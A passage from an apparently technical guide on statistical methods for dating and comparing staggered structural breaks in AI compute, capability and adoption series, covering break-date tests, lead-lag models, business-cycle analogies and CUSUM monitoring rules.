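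The final estimates put the break in nondurables and services in the first quarter of 1992 and the break in durables three years later, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. Assuming a shared break had given durables the wrong date, which made their inflation seem very persistent, with a score of 0.81 where 1 would mean that shocks never fade. With a separate break date for durables, the score dropped to 0.32.

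### How often the test misses a real difference

The inflation breaks were three years apart, in a sample of 76 quarters. Oka and Perron simulated pairs of series with 100 observations each to see how the test performs in less favourable conditions. The first series always broke at observation 35, and the second at observation 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55. The shifts ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations of the noise.

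The table gives the share of 500 simulations in which the test correctly rejected a shared break date. In each simulation, the breaks came at observations 35 and 50, with no carry-over from one period to the next.

| Shift in first series | Shift in second series | Rejected, independent noise | Rejected, noise correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 15% | 26% |
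| 0.5 | 1.5 | 23% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 55% | 73% |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 73% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 93% | 98% |

When both shifts were small, the test found the difference in dates in one simulation out of twenty. It wrongly found a difference in about one out of fifty when the dates were the same, so its result is almost uninformative for shifts this small. Having one large shift doesn't help much if the other is small, because most of the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the date of the small shift.

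A short calculation explains the pattern. If the true dates are 15 periods apart, any single date between them puts the break in the wrong place for one series or the other in each of those 15 periods. Each error costs an average of d²/2 in log-likelihood, and the statistic doubles it, so a real gap adds at most about

(length of the gap) × d².

That comes to 3.8 for shifts of 0.5, 15 for shifts of 1.0 and 34 for shifts of 1.5. The smallest value is hard to distinguish from noise, because allowing separate dates produces values of a few points even when the true dates are the same.

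By the same formula, a six-month gap between the breaks in monthly AI data would add 15 to the statistic only if both series shifted by about 1.6 standard deviations. In the simulations, a contribution of that size led to a correct rejection only slightly more than half the time.

Correlated noise makes pooling less useful, because the series repeat some of the same information, but it makes a difference in break dates easier to detect. Noise that affects both series partly cancels when one is compared with the other, so a shift in only one of them stands out.

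Strong carry-over between periods can also make the test reject too often. When 80% of each period's deviation passed into the next and the shifts were small, the test rejected a true shared date about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. An analyst should therefore treat a marginal rejection with caution.

### What a failure to reject means

When the test fails to reject a shared date, how much that says depends on the power the test had. Take an analyst who starts out thinking it equally likely that two series broke together and that they broke 15 periods apart. The rejection rates above, for independent noise, then give the probability of a real gap after the test has failed to reject:

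| Shift in both series | Probability of a real gap before the test | After a failure to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 7% |

When the shifts are large, failing to reject equal break dates is good evidence that the breaks came close together, although the test would usually miss a gap of two or three periods. When the shifts are small, the same result is almost no evidence about the gap, so it doesn't support the claim that the dates are the same.

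It is more informative to report the range of gaps that the data allow. For the ECI and the time horizon, the gap could be anything from minus 7 to plus 19 months, so neither a shared date nor a one-year lag has much support over the other.

The model of each series must be right for a rejection to show that the break dates differ, and even then the rejection doesn't show why they differ. If one series accelerated smoothly instead of breaking, a significant difference between the fitted dates may be meaningless.

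### Breaks that are close together and in a known order

Staggered breaks usually fall between sharing a single date and having entirely unrelated dates. Qu and Perron (2007) introduced a model for this middle case in *Estimating and Testing Structural Changes in Multivariate Regressions*. They call breaks "locally ordered" when the breaks are related and close together, and the analyst knows which should come first.

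The usual theory for several breaks assumes that plenty of data lie between one break and the next, so that the analyst can estimate each date almost as if the other didn't exist. That assumption fails when only a few observations separate them. If the noise in two series is correlated, an error in one date affects the best estimate of the other. The locally ordered model therefore estimates the dates jointly and considers only combinations in the expected order. For two stages, an analyst would search over pairs that satisfy

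τ₁ ≤ τ₂ ≤ τ₁ + L,

where L is the longest plausible lag. The lag table supplies L for each link.

Ruling out implausible pairs of dates makes the search smaller and leaves less room for accidental fits, but it requires the analyst to assume the order of the breaks. Under this restriction, adoption can never appear to break before inputs, even if signed contracts really did pull investment up. An estimate exactly on the boundary, with τ₁ = τ₂, may mean that the breaks coincided or that the reverse order fits better but was excluded, so it is worth fitting the model once without the restriction to check.

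Li and Perron (2017) extended this approach in *Inference on Locally Ordered Breaks in Multiple Regressions* by showing how to build joint confidence intervals for the break dates. Separate intervals give a range for each break but don't show which combinations of dates are plausible. For instance, two intervals may overlap for six months even though the data are hard to reconcile with both breaks occurring in the same month. A joint interval covers pairs of dates, so an analyst can read the shortest and longest lag between the breaks directly from it.

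In Li and Perron's simulations, the joint intervals were tighter than intervals computed for one series at a time. When the breaks were within roughly 10% of the sample length of each other, the joint intervals also contained the true dates more reliably than intervals based on the theory for widely separated breaks. In a 58-month AI record, 10% is about six months, so the method suits comparing two capability measures, or a model's release with its first appearance in benchmark scores. An expected lag of 31 months from capital spending to firms' use of AI would be more than half the record, which is much too long for this method.

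### Trends that are joined at the break

Oka and Perron's test for a shared break date excludes joined segmented trends, the form Epoch AI fitted to the ECI. The test's critical values therefore don't apply to the April and October dates.

The framework excludes joined trends because it assumes that the explanatory variables stay fixed and only the coefficients change at the break. In a joined trend, one of the explanatory variables is max(0, t − τ), which contains the break date τ. If that date moves by a month, the fitted line shifts by a month's worth of g at every later point. But a mistake in the date of a jump affects only the observations between the wrong date and the right one. Later data therefore keep improving the estimated date of a joined break, while adding almost nothing to the estimate for a jump.

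Converting the series to growth per month, as for the CUSUM, makes it possible to apply the existing test to the resulting shift in the mean, but loses most of the signal. The ECI's growth sped up by 7.1 points a year, or 0.6 points a month. If monthly readings scattered around their trend as much as the frontier models do, the noise in each month's growth would be about 4.6 points, and the shift would be only 0.13 standard deviations. The smallest shift in Oka and Perron's simulations was nearly four times as large, and even at that size the test could hardly detect differences between break dates.

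Kim, Oka, Estrada and Perron (2020) developed a method for joined trends in *Inference related to common breaks in a multivariate system with joined segmented trends*. They worked with global and hemispheric temperatures and with radiative forcing, which measures how greenhouse gases and other factors change the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and emits. Both kinds of series seem to follow a straight trend whose slope increased sharply in the early 1960s and decreased in the 1990s.

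The team tested whether the slopes of temperature and forcing changed at the same dates, and whether the slowdown in temperatures was more than natural variation. They concluded that both were true. The AI problem is similar in structure, with an upstream series that should drive a downstream one. But climate scientists have a well-established physical reason to expect forcing to affect temperature, and a much longer record. Shared break dates in AI series would support a causal claim much less strongly, because feedback runs in both directions and the lags are uncertain.

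An analyst who doesn't want to derive a new test can get a similar answer by simulation. The analyst fits joined trends to both series with one shared break date, then generates thousands of artificial pairs from that fit, with the same release dates, noise and correlation as the real data. Estimating a separate break date for each series in every pair gives the distribution of gaps to expect when the true gap is zero. The six-month gap between the ECI and the time horizon would count as a lag only if it fell in the outer 5% of that distribution.

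## Model how a break passes from one series to the next

The gap between two break dates measures the delay as a single number. To work out when a break in computing power should appear in benchmark scores, an analyst also needs to know how much of the change reaches the scores and over how many months. Several kinds of model estimate some or all of this, and they differ mainly in what the analyst has to assume beforehand.

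### Four lead-lag models

Cross-correlation makes the fewest assumptions. The analyst shifts the upstream series by k periods, correlates it with the downstream series, repeats this for every plausible k and picks the lag with the highest correlation. This can easily produce false positives. With 58 monthly observations, the correlation between two series of pure noise falls outside ±0.26 about 5% of the time, so an analyst who tries 25 lags should expect about one correlation outside that range by chance. The method also doesn't estimate how much the downstream series moves.

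A distributed-lag regression does estimate that. It explains the downstream series y by current and past values of the upstream series x:

y(t) = a + β₀·x(t) + β₁·x(t−1) + … + β_K·x(t−K) + noise.

The sum of the β coefficients is the pass-through, the lasting change in y after a lasting one-unit change in x. The mean lag is the average of the lags, each weighted by its coefficient's share of that sum.

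Long lags use up data quickly. January 2022 to September 2026 is only 19 quarters, and the likely end-to-end lag in the lag table is 31 months, or a little over ten quarters. A regression with lags from 0 to 10 has 12 coefficients, but only 9 of the quarters have a full lag history, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. The analyst has to restrict the lag coefficients, for example to a smooth hump with a centre and a width. That leaves four numbers to estimate from nine observations, which is possible but not very informative.

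A vector autoregression explains each series by the past values of both. It allows feedback, which suits AI because revenue also pays for chips. The usual test is for Granger causality, which means that the past of x improves forecasts of y beyond what the past of y provides. Despite the name, the test shows only that x helps predict y. If companies correctly anticipate demand and spend ahead of it, for example, spending will Granger-cause use without being the reason for it.

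Regime-switching models assume that a hidden state, such as expansion or recession, sets a series' average growth rate, and that the state has a fixed probability of changing in each period. In the lagged version, both series pass through the same states, but one changes κ periods after the other. The analyst estimates κ along with the model's other parameters. Because κ describes the timing of lasting changes, it is closer to a propagation lag than anything the other models estimate.

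In *What Do the Leading Indicators Lead?*, Hamilton and Perez-Quiros (1996) fitted such a model to US gross national product (GNP) and the composite leading index, which combines series that tend to turn before the economy does. The index changed regime about one quarter before GNP. Yet a simpler linear model forecast GNP better, so a model that describes the sequence of breaks well may not be the best one for forecasting. The linear model used the index's growth in the previous quarter and an error-correction term, which measures how far the two series have drifted apart in level. A likely reason for its better forecasts is that every quarter helps to estimate a linear model, while only the few quarters around turning points help to estimate the lag in a regime-switching model.

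### Why the estimated lag may be the wrong one

A lag estimated from every quarter mostly reflects quarters without a break, so it may be too short for a break. Suppose a cloud provider usually has some idle chips. It can meet an ordinary rise in demand within days, and a regression on data from ordinary years would find a very short lag. But a lasting rise uses up the idle chips and requires a new building, which takes more than a year. Customers may similarly ignore one good model and reorganise their work only after several. Lead times also grow with scale, so a large break should take longer to pass through than the small fluctuations before it.

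Trends cause a different problem. Suppose the logarithm of computing power rises by 0.12 a month and the logarithm of the time horizon by 0.10, both in perfectly straight lines. Then

log horizon(t) = constant + (0.10/0.12) × log compute(t − k)

holds exactly for every k. A change in the lag changes only the constant. The correlation is 1 at all lags, and it would also be 1 if the analyst replaced computing power with any unrelated quantity that grows steadily. Real series wander around their trends, but the result is much the same: two growing series can give a high R² and an impressive t-statistic with no connection between them.

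Using growth rates removes the shared trend but also, as with the ECI, most of the signal. An error-correction model is a reasonable compromise because it uses both growth rates and levels. It helps only if the levels move together in the long run, and a few years of AI data can't establish that.

### A sharp break becomes a ramp

Suppose the lag is known exactly and the noise in both series has a standard deviation of 1. Upstream growth rises by 1 standard deviation in quarter 0 and stays there. Half of the rise passes to downstream growth over quarters 2 to 6, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. By quarter 4 the weights add up to 0.7, so mean downstream growth has risen by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 standard deviations.

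Each series has a CUSUM tuned to its own final shift, d. For the downstream series, d is 0.5, so each observation x contributes 0.5·x − 0.125.

| Quarter after the upstream break | Weight arriving | Downstream growth above old mean | Average contribution to downstream CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.100 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.050 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.35 | +0.050 |
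| 5 | 0.2 | 0.45 | +0.100 |
| 6 onwards | 0.1, then 0 | 0.50 | +0.125 |

A sharp upstream break reaches the downstream series as a ramp of half the size. With a threshold of 5, the upstream alarm comes after about 5/0.5 = 10 quarters. The downstream chart would need 5/0.125 = 40 quarters even if the whole shift arrived immediately. The ramp adds about four quarters, so the downstream alarm comes about eleven years after the upstream break.

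Most of that delay arises because the shift is smaller downstream. If the whole rise passed through over the same quarters, the downstream alarm would come after about 14 quarters, so spreading the change out adds one year and halving it adds seven and a half. Part of the difference comes from using the same threshold on both charts, which makes false alarms rarer downstream. Setting the downstream threshold so that both charts have the same false-alarm rate would cut the 40 quarters to about 34.

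The two alarms come eight and a half years apart, although the mean lag is only

0.1×2 + 0.2×3 + 0.4×4 + 0.2×5 + 0.1×6 = 4 quarters.

The gap between alarms is therefore a very poor estimate of the propagation lag. Estimated break dates are better in principle, because a single step fitted to the ramp would start in quarter 4, when growth passes half of its final rise. But their 95% intervals, calculated as ±11/d², are ±11 quarters for the upstream date and ±44 for the downstream one, which is far too wide to measure a four-quarter lag.

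A one-off jump in the upstream level would be even harder to trace downstream. Upstream growth would rise for one quarter, and downstream growth would then be higher by 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 before returning to normal. The largest of these increases is a fifth of a standard deviation, so a monitor of downstream growth would almost certainly miss the jump.

### Lags between business-cycle turning points

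Even in economics, where there are far more turning points to study, a single lag is often wrong. In *Do Leading Indicators Lead Peaks More Than Troughs?*, Paap, Segers and van Dijk (2007) gave the regime-switching model one lead for peaks, when the economy turns down, and another for troughs. They compared monthly US industrial production with the Conference Board's leading index from January 1959 to June 2004. Before looking at the data, they treated every shift from a 12-month lag to a 12-month lead as equally likely.

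The index led production by 7.3 months at peaks and 3.5 months at troughs. When Paap and colleagues restricted the model to a single lead for both, the estimate was 3.6 months. Anyone relying on that estimate would have expected about half the actual warning before a recession.

The strength of the evidence depends on how the model treats noise. US growth became much less volatile around 1984. A model that ignored this gave a Bayes factor of about 2,200 in favour of separate leads. Allowing for the change reduced it to 9, which still favours separate leads, but much less strongly.

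The estimated lead also depends on the choice of downstream series. The published version, Paap's *Do leading indicators lead peaks more than troughs?* (2009), replaces industrial production with a composite of indicators that move with the economy. The lead at peaks grows to almost a year, and the lead at troughs is about one quarter.

An AI slowdown may spread with a different lag than an acceleration. When growth in chip spending slows, the chips already installed keep working, and a developer can give training a larger share of them. Capabilities might then keep improving at their old pace for longer than they took to respond when spending rose. The lag table comes almost entirely from cases of expansion, so it is a weak guide to how a slowdown would spread.

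Stock and Watson (2014), in *Estimating turning points using large data sets*, worked with many more series: 270 monthly measures of the US economy between 1959 and 2010. They started from the 16 peaks and troughs on the NBER's list, looked for each series' own turn within 12 months either side, and described it as

turning point of a series = common date + lag of its class + residual.

Personal income turned 2.0 months before the common date, sales 1.1 months before and industrial production 0.8 months before. Employment turned 2.7 months after.

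They also tried giving every series its own lag, but for some recessions the resulting dates differed from those of every other method. Many series appeared in only a few of the episodes, so there was little data for estimating their individual lags. Grouping series into classes with a shared lag solved much of this problem, and AI series could be grouped by stage in the same way.

Even a class lag is an average over episodes, so the lag in a single episode can differ from it. Around the trough of March 1991, most series turned between December 1990 and July 1991, but a smaller cluster, mainly employment series, turned in early 1992. Employment lagged by an average of 5.4 months in that episode, twice its usual lag. The late series shifted the mean turning date to about two months after the official trough but hardly changed the most common date.

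Stock and Watson searched only within 12 months of a known turning point, so they did not have to decide whether a turning point had happened at all, and they could not have found a longer lag. This limitation matters for AI, where most of the expected lags would be longer than 12 months.

### Bubbles that moved from market to market

Phillips and Yu (2011), in *Dating the timeline of financial bubbles during the subprime crisis*, studied a case that looks more like staggered breaks, because the change reached each market months or years after the last. They defined a bubble as a period of explosive growth. For each series they fitted

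X(t) = μ + δ·X(t−1) + noise,

adding one observation at a time. An ordinary asset price wanders, with δ close to 1, while a δ above 1 makes each rise feed a larger one. The bubble starts when the test statistic for δ first rises above a critical value and ends when it falls back below it.

| Series | Bubble begins | Bubble ends |
|---|---|---|
| US house prices relative to rents | February 2002 | December 2007 |
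| Crude oil price relative to US inventories | March 2008 | July 2008 |
| Gap between the yields of lower-rated and top-rated bonds | 22 September 2008 | 20 April 2009 |

These dates fit an account in which investors moved from housing into other assets, whose prices then collapsed as the recession deepened. But Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas published that account in autumn 2008, after the housing and oil bubbles had burst, so only the final part of the sequence tested a prediction.

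Phillips and Yu tested whether a bubble had moved from one market to another by checking whether δ in the second market rose as δ in the first fell. They ran a regression over the months between the two peaks: 32 months for housing and oil, and 30 for housing and bonds. Both results were significant at the 1% level. But the test divides the estimated effect by a scaling factor that the analyst chooses. Across three choices, the statistic for oil ranged from −20.85 to −2.33, and −2.33 only just reaches the 1% level. A factor 50% larger than the one that produced −2.33 would have made the result insignificant even at the 5% level.

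Trends can mislead here too. Both estimates of δ come from samples that grow month by month, so they can drift in opposite directions even if the markets are not linked. Phillips and Yu warn about this and treat a significant result as evidence of association, not cause.

A comparison with other commodities is probably more persuasive. Heating oil had a bubble at almost the same time as crude oil, but coffee, cotton, cocoa, sugar and feeder cattle had none. A general rise in commodity prices would probably have reached some of those five. An AI study could likewise check series that the supposed cause should not affect, such as cloud revenue from customers who don't use AI.

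Computing power used for AI already grows exponentially, so δ is above 1 from the beginning and the bubble test would report a bubble in almost every year. An analyst would have to take logarithms of the data and test for growth faster than exponential.

### From computing power to time horizons

For AI, the most explicit model of one link comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They ask what would happen to METR's time horizon if computing power grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

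Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training and E is the computing power used for experiments. A measures the quality of the algorithms, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. In the second equation, which describes research, more experiments improve algorithms faster, with returns that depend on λ. A positive β makes further improvements harder as algorithms get better.

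If E grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of A settles at (λ/β)·g. Suppose also that training and experiments keep constant shares of total computing power. Then

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g,

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and, from earlier work on OpenAI, take λ/β to be about 0.95. Multiplied out, each 1% of growth in computing power lengthens the time horizon by about 0.9%. If growth in computing power halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

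They applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power, in which growth slows around 2028. On that path, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Higher milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

The model is much more informative about the size of the effect than about its timing. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the change affects the time horizon instantly, though they acknowledge that training alone takes time. An analyst could add a lag by relating growth in the time horizon to growth in computing power several months earlier. The lag between working chips and public release is probably 10 months, so a slowdown in computing power growth in January 2028 would start to appear in published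 time horizons around November.

The research equation implies a further delay. Suppose λ is 1 and experimental compute grows 4.5-fold a year until its growth rate suddenly halves. Algorithms then keep improving faster than the new rate can sustain. It takes about six and a half months for half of the slowdown in algorithms to appear, and more than two years for nine tenths. Slower growth in training compute accounts for about half of the total effect, and that half appears immediately in the model. So even here, a sharp break upstream reaches the time horizon as a step followed by a ramp.

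It is harder to judge how far to trust the assumed link. In the historical data, both series rise steadily from about 2019 to 2025, so their levels can't show whether one drives the other or with what lag. Whitfill and colleagues therefore added a test that doesn't depend on dates. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same and computing power varies. A single slope relating the logarithms of computing power and time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute.

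This is decent support for a link between training compute and the time horizon across a roughly 10,000-fold range, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. The gains also seem to level off slightly for the largest models, and the forecast is very sensitive to this. Allowing for it increased the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

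The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to October 2024 also fits the model poorly. If the time horizon started to grow 40% faster while OpenAI's research computing power stayed close to its old trend, the ratio between the two growth rates changed. Reasoning models are a plausible explanation, since Whitfill and colleagues exclude from their totals the computing power that models use when answering.

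The effect of a slowdown in computing power is also disputed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicts that developers would invest more in algorithms when computing power is limited, partly offsetting the slowdown. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, less computing power slows algorithmic progress as well. In a version where that progress also depends on the number of researchers, halving the growth of computing power cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. Their main model also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research enough to overcome a shortage of chips. If that happened, capabilities could accelerate during a slowdown in computing power, and the estimated pass-through would have the wrong sign.

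### What one or two sequences can show

The AI record since 2022 has perhaps one or two sequences in which a break might have passed through investment, capabilities and adoption, compared with the eight recessions the NBER lists between 1960 and 2009. No choice of model can make up for having so few examples.

A single sequence of breaks can be used to estimate the lag in that sequence, with a margin of error that comes from the break dates. It cannot be used to estimate how much the lag varies between sequences. Business cycles suggest that this variation is large. According to Paap and colleagues, the leading index has turned 8 to 20 months before post-war downturns, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 4 months. If AI lags varied by the same amount, the next lag could be 11 months longer or shorter than the first, even if the analyst had measured the first one perfectly.

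Two sequences are only slightly better. Suppose the observed lags are 10 and 14 months. Their average is 12, but the standard 95% interval for the true average runs from −13 to +37 months, because two lags give a very poor estimate of the spread. The share of upstream breaks that pass through at all is just as uncertain. If downstream breaks followed both times, the true share could still be as low as 22%.

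The remaining information has to come from other sources, such as individual data centres and companies, which provide dozens of observed delays. Pooling these by stage, as Stock and Watson did with their classes, can give a fairly good estimate of the time from construction to use. But the delays describe ordinary projects, mostly from the same few years of rapid expansion, so they can't show how quickly a break in the total would spread.

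A Bayesian estimate makes the reliance on outside evidence explicit. Take an expected lag of 10 months from working chips to public release, with a standard deviation of 4. Suppose the estimated break dates are 16 months apart, with a standard error of 8, about the same as for the gap between the ECI and the time horizon. Each figure counts in proportion to one over its squared error, so the expected lag gets 80% of the weight and the new data 20%:

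0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 = 11.2 months.

The standard deviation falls from 4.0 to 3.6. The sequence has moved the estimate by only 1.2 months, from 10 to 11.2, so the result is still mostly the analyst's initial judgement. Anyone who reports the 11.2 should also report the starting value of 10 and the estimates from a few other starting values. For instance, starting from 6 months gives an estimate of 8, and starting from 15 gives 15.2.

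## Work out what a simultaneity rule costs

A lag estimated from one or two sequences can easily be a year out, so an analyst may prefer to ignore lags and simply wait until the series agree. The cost of waiting depends on what "agree" means, because the word covers three procedures that behave very differently:

- A common-date fit looks back over a finished record and finds the single date that suits all the series best.
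- A pooled chart adds the evidence from all the series into one CUSUM every quarter, on the assumption that they all shift together.
- An alarm-matching rule gives each series its own CUSUM and accepts a break only if the alarms come close together.

One example is enough to compare them. It has three independent series, one for each stage, observed quarterly, with noise of standard deviation 1. When a series breaks, its mean rises permanently by 1. Shifts in AI data are probably much smaller, and so harder to detect. All the results below are approximate. Most follow the average path of the series and ignore the noise, and this omission changes some figures noticeably.

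### One date fitted to a finished record

Suppose the record covers 40 quarters and the mean of one series rises from 0 to 1 after quarter b. The analyst splits the record after quarter k and gives each side its own mean. The sum of squared errors then falls by

k(40−k)/40 × (difference between the two means)².

This is the squared signal at split k. If k comes before b, the early side averages 0 and the late side, which mixes old and new values, averages (40−b)/(40−k). If k comes after b, the early side is the mixed one and the difference between the means is b/k. Substituting these into the formula gives

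(40−b)²·k / (40(40−k)) for k up to b,

b²·(40−k) / (40k) for k after b.

Both expressions equal b(40−b)/40 at the correct date. The signals of independent series add together, and *Common change point estimation in panel data* (2017) likewise measures the total signal as the sum of the squared shifts across series.

If the three breaks come after quarters 20, 24 and 28, the best common date is quarter 24:

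| Break after quarter | Signal at its own date | Signal at the common date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 24 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 28 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| **Total** | **28.0** | **21.7** |

The common date keeps 77% of the signal. With breaks after quarters 16, 24 and 32, the best common date is still quarter 24, but the total falls from 25.6 to 16.3, which is 64% of the signal. Staggered breaks therefore weaken the signal in a common-date fit but don't eliminate it.

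Separate dates also need a higher threshold, because each of the three searches can pick a split that fits well by chance. If the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the record, the large-sample 5% threshold is about 14 for one shared date and roughly 20 for three separate ones. With four-quarter gaps, both fits exceed their thresholds by about 8 points. With eight-quarter gaps, the fit with separate dates exceeds its threshold by about 6 points and the fit with a shared date by only 2. An analyst who only wants to know whether anything changed therefore loses almost nothing by assuming a common date when the gaps are one year, but loses a good deal when they are two.

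Requiring a common break date distorts the estimates more than it weakens detection. A common date of quarter 24 is four quarters late for one series and four quarters early for another. It also lowers their estimated shifts to 0.83 and 0.75 instead of 1, or to 0.67 and 0.5 with eight-quarter gaps. An analyst who used the fit to measure how much of a change passed downstream would get the wrong amount and a lag of zero.

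If only one series breaks, and it does so after quarter 20, the common-date fit captures its full signal of 10. That is below the fit's threshold of 14, although it would just pass the threshold of about 9 for a test of that series alone. The two unbroken series don't reduce the signal, but they add noise, which raises the threshold.

Hallgren, Heard and Turcotte (2021), in *Changepoint detection on a graph of time series*, studied a weaker version of the same assumption. Their model lets each series break on its own but requires less evidence for a break if related series break too. They simulated 30 series of 300 periods and spread the breaks in related series over three dates, 5, 10 or 15 periods apart. In one version of the model, breaks supported each other only if they were exactly simultaneous, while another version allowed lags of up to 30 periods. As the gaps grew, the simultaneous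 version tended to make larger errors, measured by a score that penalises both missed breaks and wrong dates. A third version, which estimated the longest lag from the data, tended to do worse than the one with a fixed 30-period limit. That is a reason to write down plausible lags beforehand.

### One chart that assumes a shared shift

The pooled chart adds x − 0.5 from each series every quarter, so the drift of the sum depends on how many have broken:

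| Series that have broken | Average drift per quarter |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +1.5 |

If m of N equal series have broken, the drift is (2m − N)·d²/2, which is positive only when more than half have broken. Until then, the unbroken series cancel the evidence from the broken ones.

With a threshold of 5, simultaneous breaks trigger the alarm after 5/1.5 ≈ 3.3 quarters. If the breaks are four quarters apart, the sum stays near zero for the first four quarters, gains 2 points over the next four, and gains the remaining 3 in another two, so the alarm comes 10 quarters after the first break. With gaps of eight quarters, it comes after 16.7. A chart on the first series alone takes 5/0.5 = 10 quarters, regardless of the other series.

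These figures understate the effect of noise. The sum is rarely at zero when the second series breaks, and sometimes it has already climbed much of the way to the threshold. Tracking the full distribution of the sum from quarter to quarter gives average delays of about 4 quarters for simultaneous breaks, 9 for four-quarter gaps and 13 for eight-quarter gaps. Calculated the same way, the delay for the chart on the first series alone is about 9.5 quarters. The pooled chart is therefore about as fast as the single chart with four-quarter gaps, and clearly slower with eight-quarter gaps.

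The comparison is reasonably fair on false alarms. A table from SAS, which makes statistical software, gives the single chart an average of 931 quarters between false alarms at this threshold, and 10.4 quarters to detect a shift of 1 if the sum starts at zero. For the pooled chart, Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, sets out a formula from the statistician Siegmund. For drift μ and noise of 1, the average time to an alarm is

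(2μH − 1 + e^(−2μH)) / (2μ²), where H = threshold + 1.166.

The sum of three series has noise of √3, so the analyst first divides the drift and the threshold by √3. With no break, the formula gives about 740 quarters.

The same formula covers the worst case for the pooled chart, in which only the first series ever breaks. The drift stays at −0.5, so the sum does not tend to rise and only a run of high random noise can trigger an alarm. That takes about 42 quarters on average, compared with 10 for the single chart. Examples would be a surge in investment that never led to better models, or a new training method that raised benchmark scores but changed neither spending nor use.

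Brief changes cause the same problem. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) illustrates it with three data streams that register a short event one after another, without overlap. If that happened in the example here, at most one series would be shifted at any time, so the drift would never rise above −0.5. A jump in level appears as a brief change when the analyst monitors growth.

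**How long a gap can pooling tolerate?** For equal gaps of g quarters, up to 10, the average path to an alarm takes

3.3 + 1.67·g quarters.

Each extra quarter of lag therefore delays detection by more than a quarter. The pooled chart and the single chart are equally fast at g = 4. For shifts of size d, with each chart tuned to that size, they are equally fast when the gap is 0.8 × threshold/d², which is 40% of the time the first series needs alone. With shifts of 0.5, a chart on the first series takes 40 quarters, and pooling is faster for any gap under 16 quarters. A lag of a year or two matters less for weak breaks, because they take so long to detect that evidence from the later series can still arrive in time to help.

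Under the likely lags in the lag table, the breaks in AI capabilities and adoption come 25 and 31 months after the break in capital spending. On the average path, the pooled chart would signal a break about 13 quarters after spending broke, three quarters later than a chart on spending alone. That extra delay is moderate if all three stages break, but it would be much longer if only spending did.

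The requirement that more than half the series break applies only when their expected shifts are equal. Otherwise, the sum rises once the squared shifts of the broken series add up to more than those of the unbroken ones. Suppose the analyst expects a shift of 1 in inputs and 0.5 in each of the other two stages. If only inputs break, the drift is 0.5 − 0.125 − 0.125 = +0.25. The chart then rises, but it takes 20 quarters to reach 5, twice as long as a chart of inputs alone.

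### Estimate each shift instead of assuming it

The negative drift comes from the assumption that every series has shifted by 1. Over the n quarters since a candidate break date, a series with an average of x̄ contributes

n·(δ·x̄ − δ²/2)

to the log-likelihood ratio, where δ is the size of the shift. If the analyst fixes δ at 1, an unbroken series contributes −n/2 on average, and the penalty grows every quarter. If the analyst instead chooses the δ that fits best, the answer is δ = x̄ and the contribution becomes

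n·x̄²/2,

which can't be negative. For an unbroken series it averages 0.5 however long the stretch lasts. For a series that broke at the candidate date it averages n/2 + 0.5.

Ten quarters after a break in the first series alone, the total is 5 − 5 − 5 = −5 with the assumed shifts and 5.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6.5 with the estimated shifts. The common-date fit also estimates each shift separately, so unbroken series didn't reduce its signal.

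Estimating the shifts requires a higher threshold, because noise in all three series then pushes the total up. The threshold of 14 for the common-date fit corresponds to 7 on this scale, since the log-likelihood is half the squared signal. The average path reaches 7 after 11 quarters. A monitor that repeats the search every quarter would need an even higher threshold to keep false alarms rare, so it would probably be a few quarters slower than a chart on the first series. But the analyst doesn't need to know in advance which series will break or by how much. If only increases matter, the analyst can set negative estimates of δ to zero, which halves the average contribution of an unbroken series.

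Xie and colleagues say the main practical drawback is that the analyst usually can't update this statistic from its last value, as is possible with a CUSUM, and has to search past dates again with each new observation. This takes a lot of computation for long sensor records, so analysts usually search only a recent window. For three quarterly series, the computation is negligible.

Rules built for staggered breaks, such as summing CUSUMs that each reset to zero separately, also prevent series that haven't broken from lowering the total. They are still slow to detect a change unless it is fairly widespread. In one set of simulations in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025), such a sum took 37 periods to detect a change when 5 series changed and 8 periods when 25 did.

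### Alarms that must fall close together

The alarm-matching rule has a different weakness, because it can fail even when the breaks are perfectly simultaneous. For a sum with drift μ and noise σ, the time to reach the threshold has a variance of about

threshold × σ²/μ³ = 5 × 1/0.5³ = 40.

The standard deviation of each alarm time is therefore about 6.3 quarters. The difference between two independent alarm times has a standard deviation of √80, or about 8.9 quarters.

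Suppose the rule requires two alarms within two quarters of each other. If both series broke in the same quarter, a normal approximation gives a 22% chance that the alarms are close enough. Alarm times are skewed towards early values, which raises the chance somewhat, to an estimated 25% or so. The rule would therefore miss about 75% of truly simultaneous breaks. If all three alarms have to fall within two quarters, it succeeds perhaps one time in fifteen.

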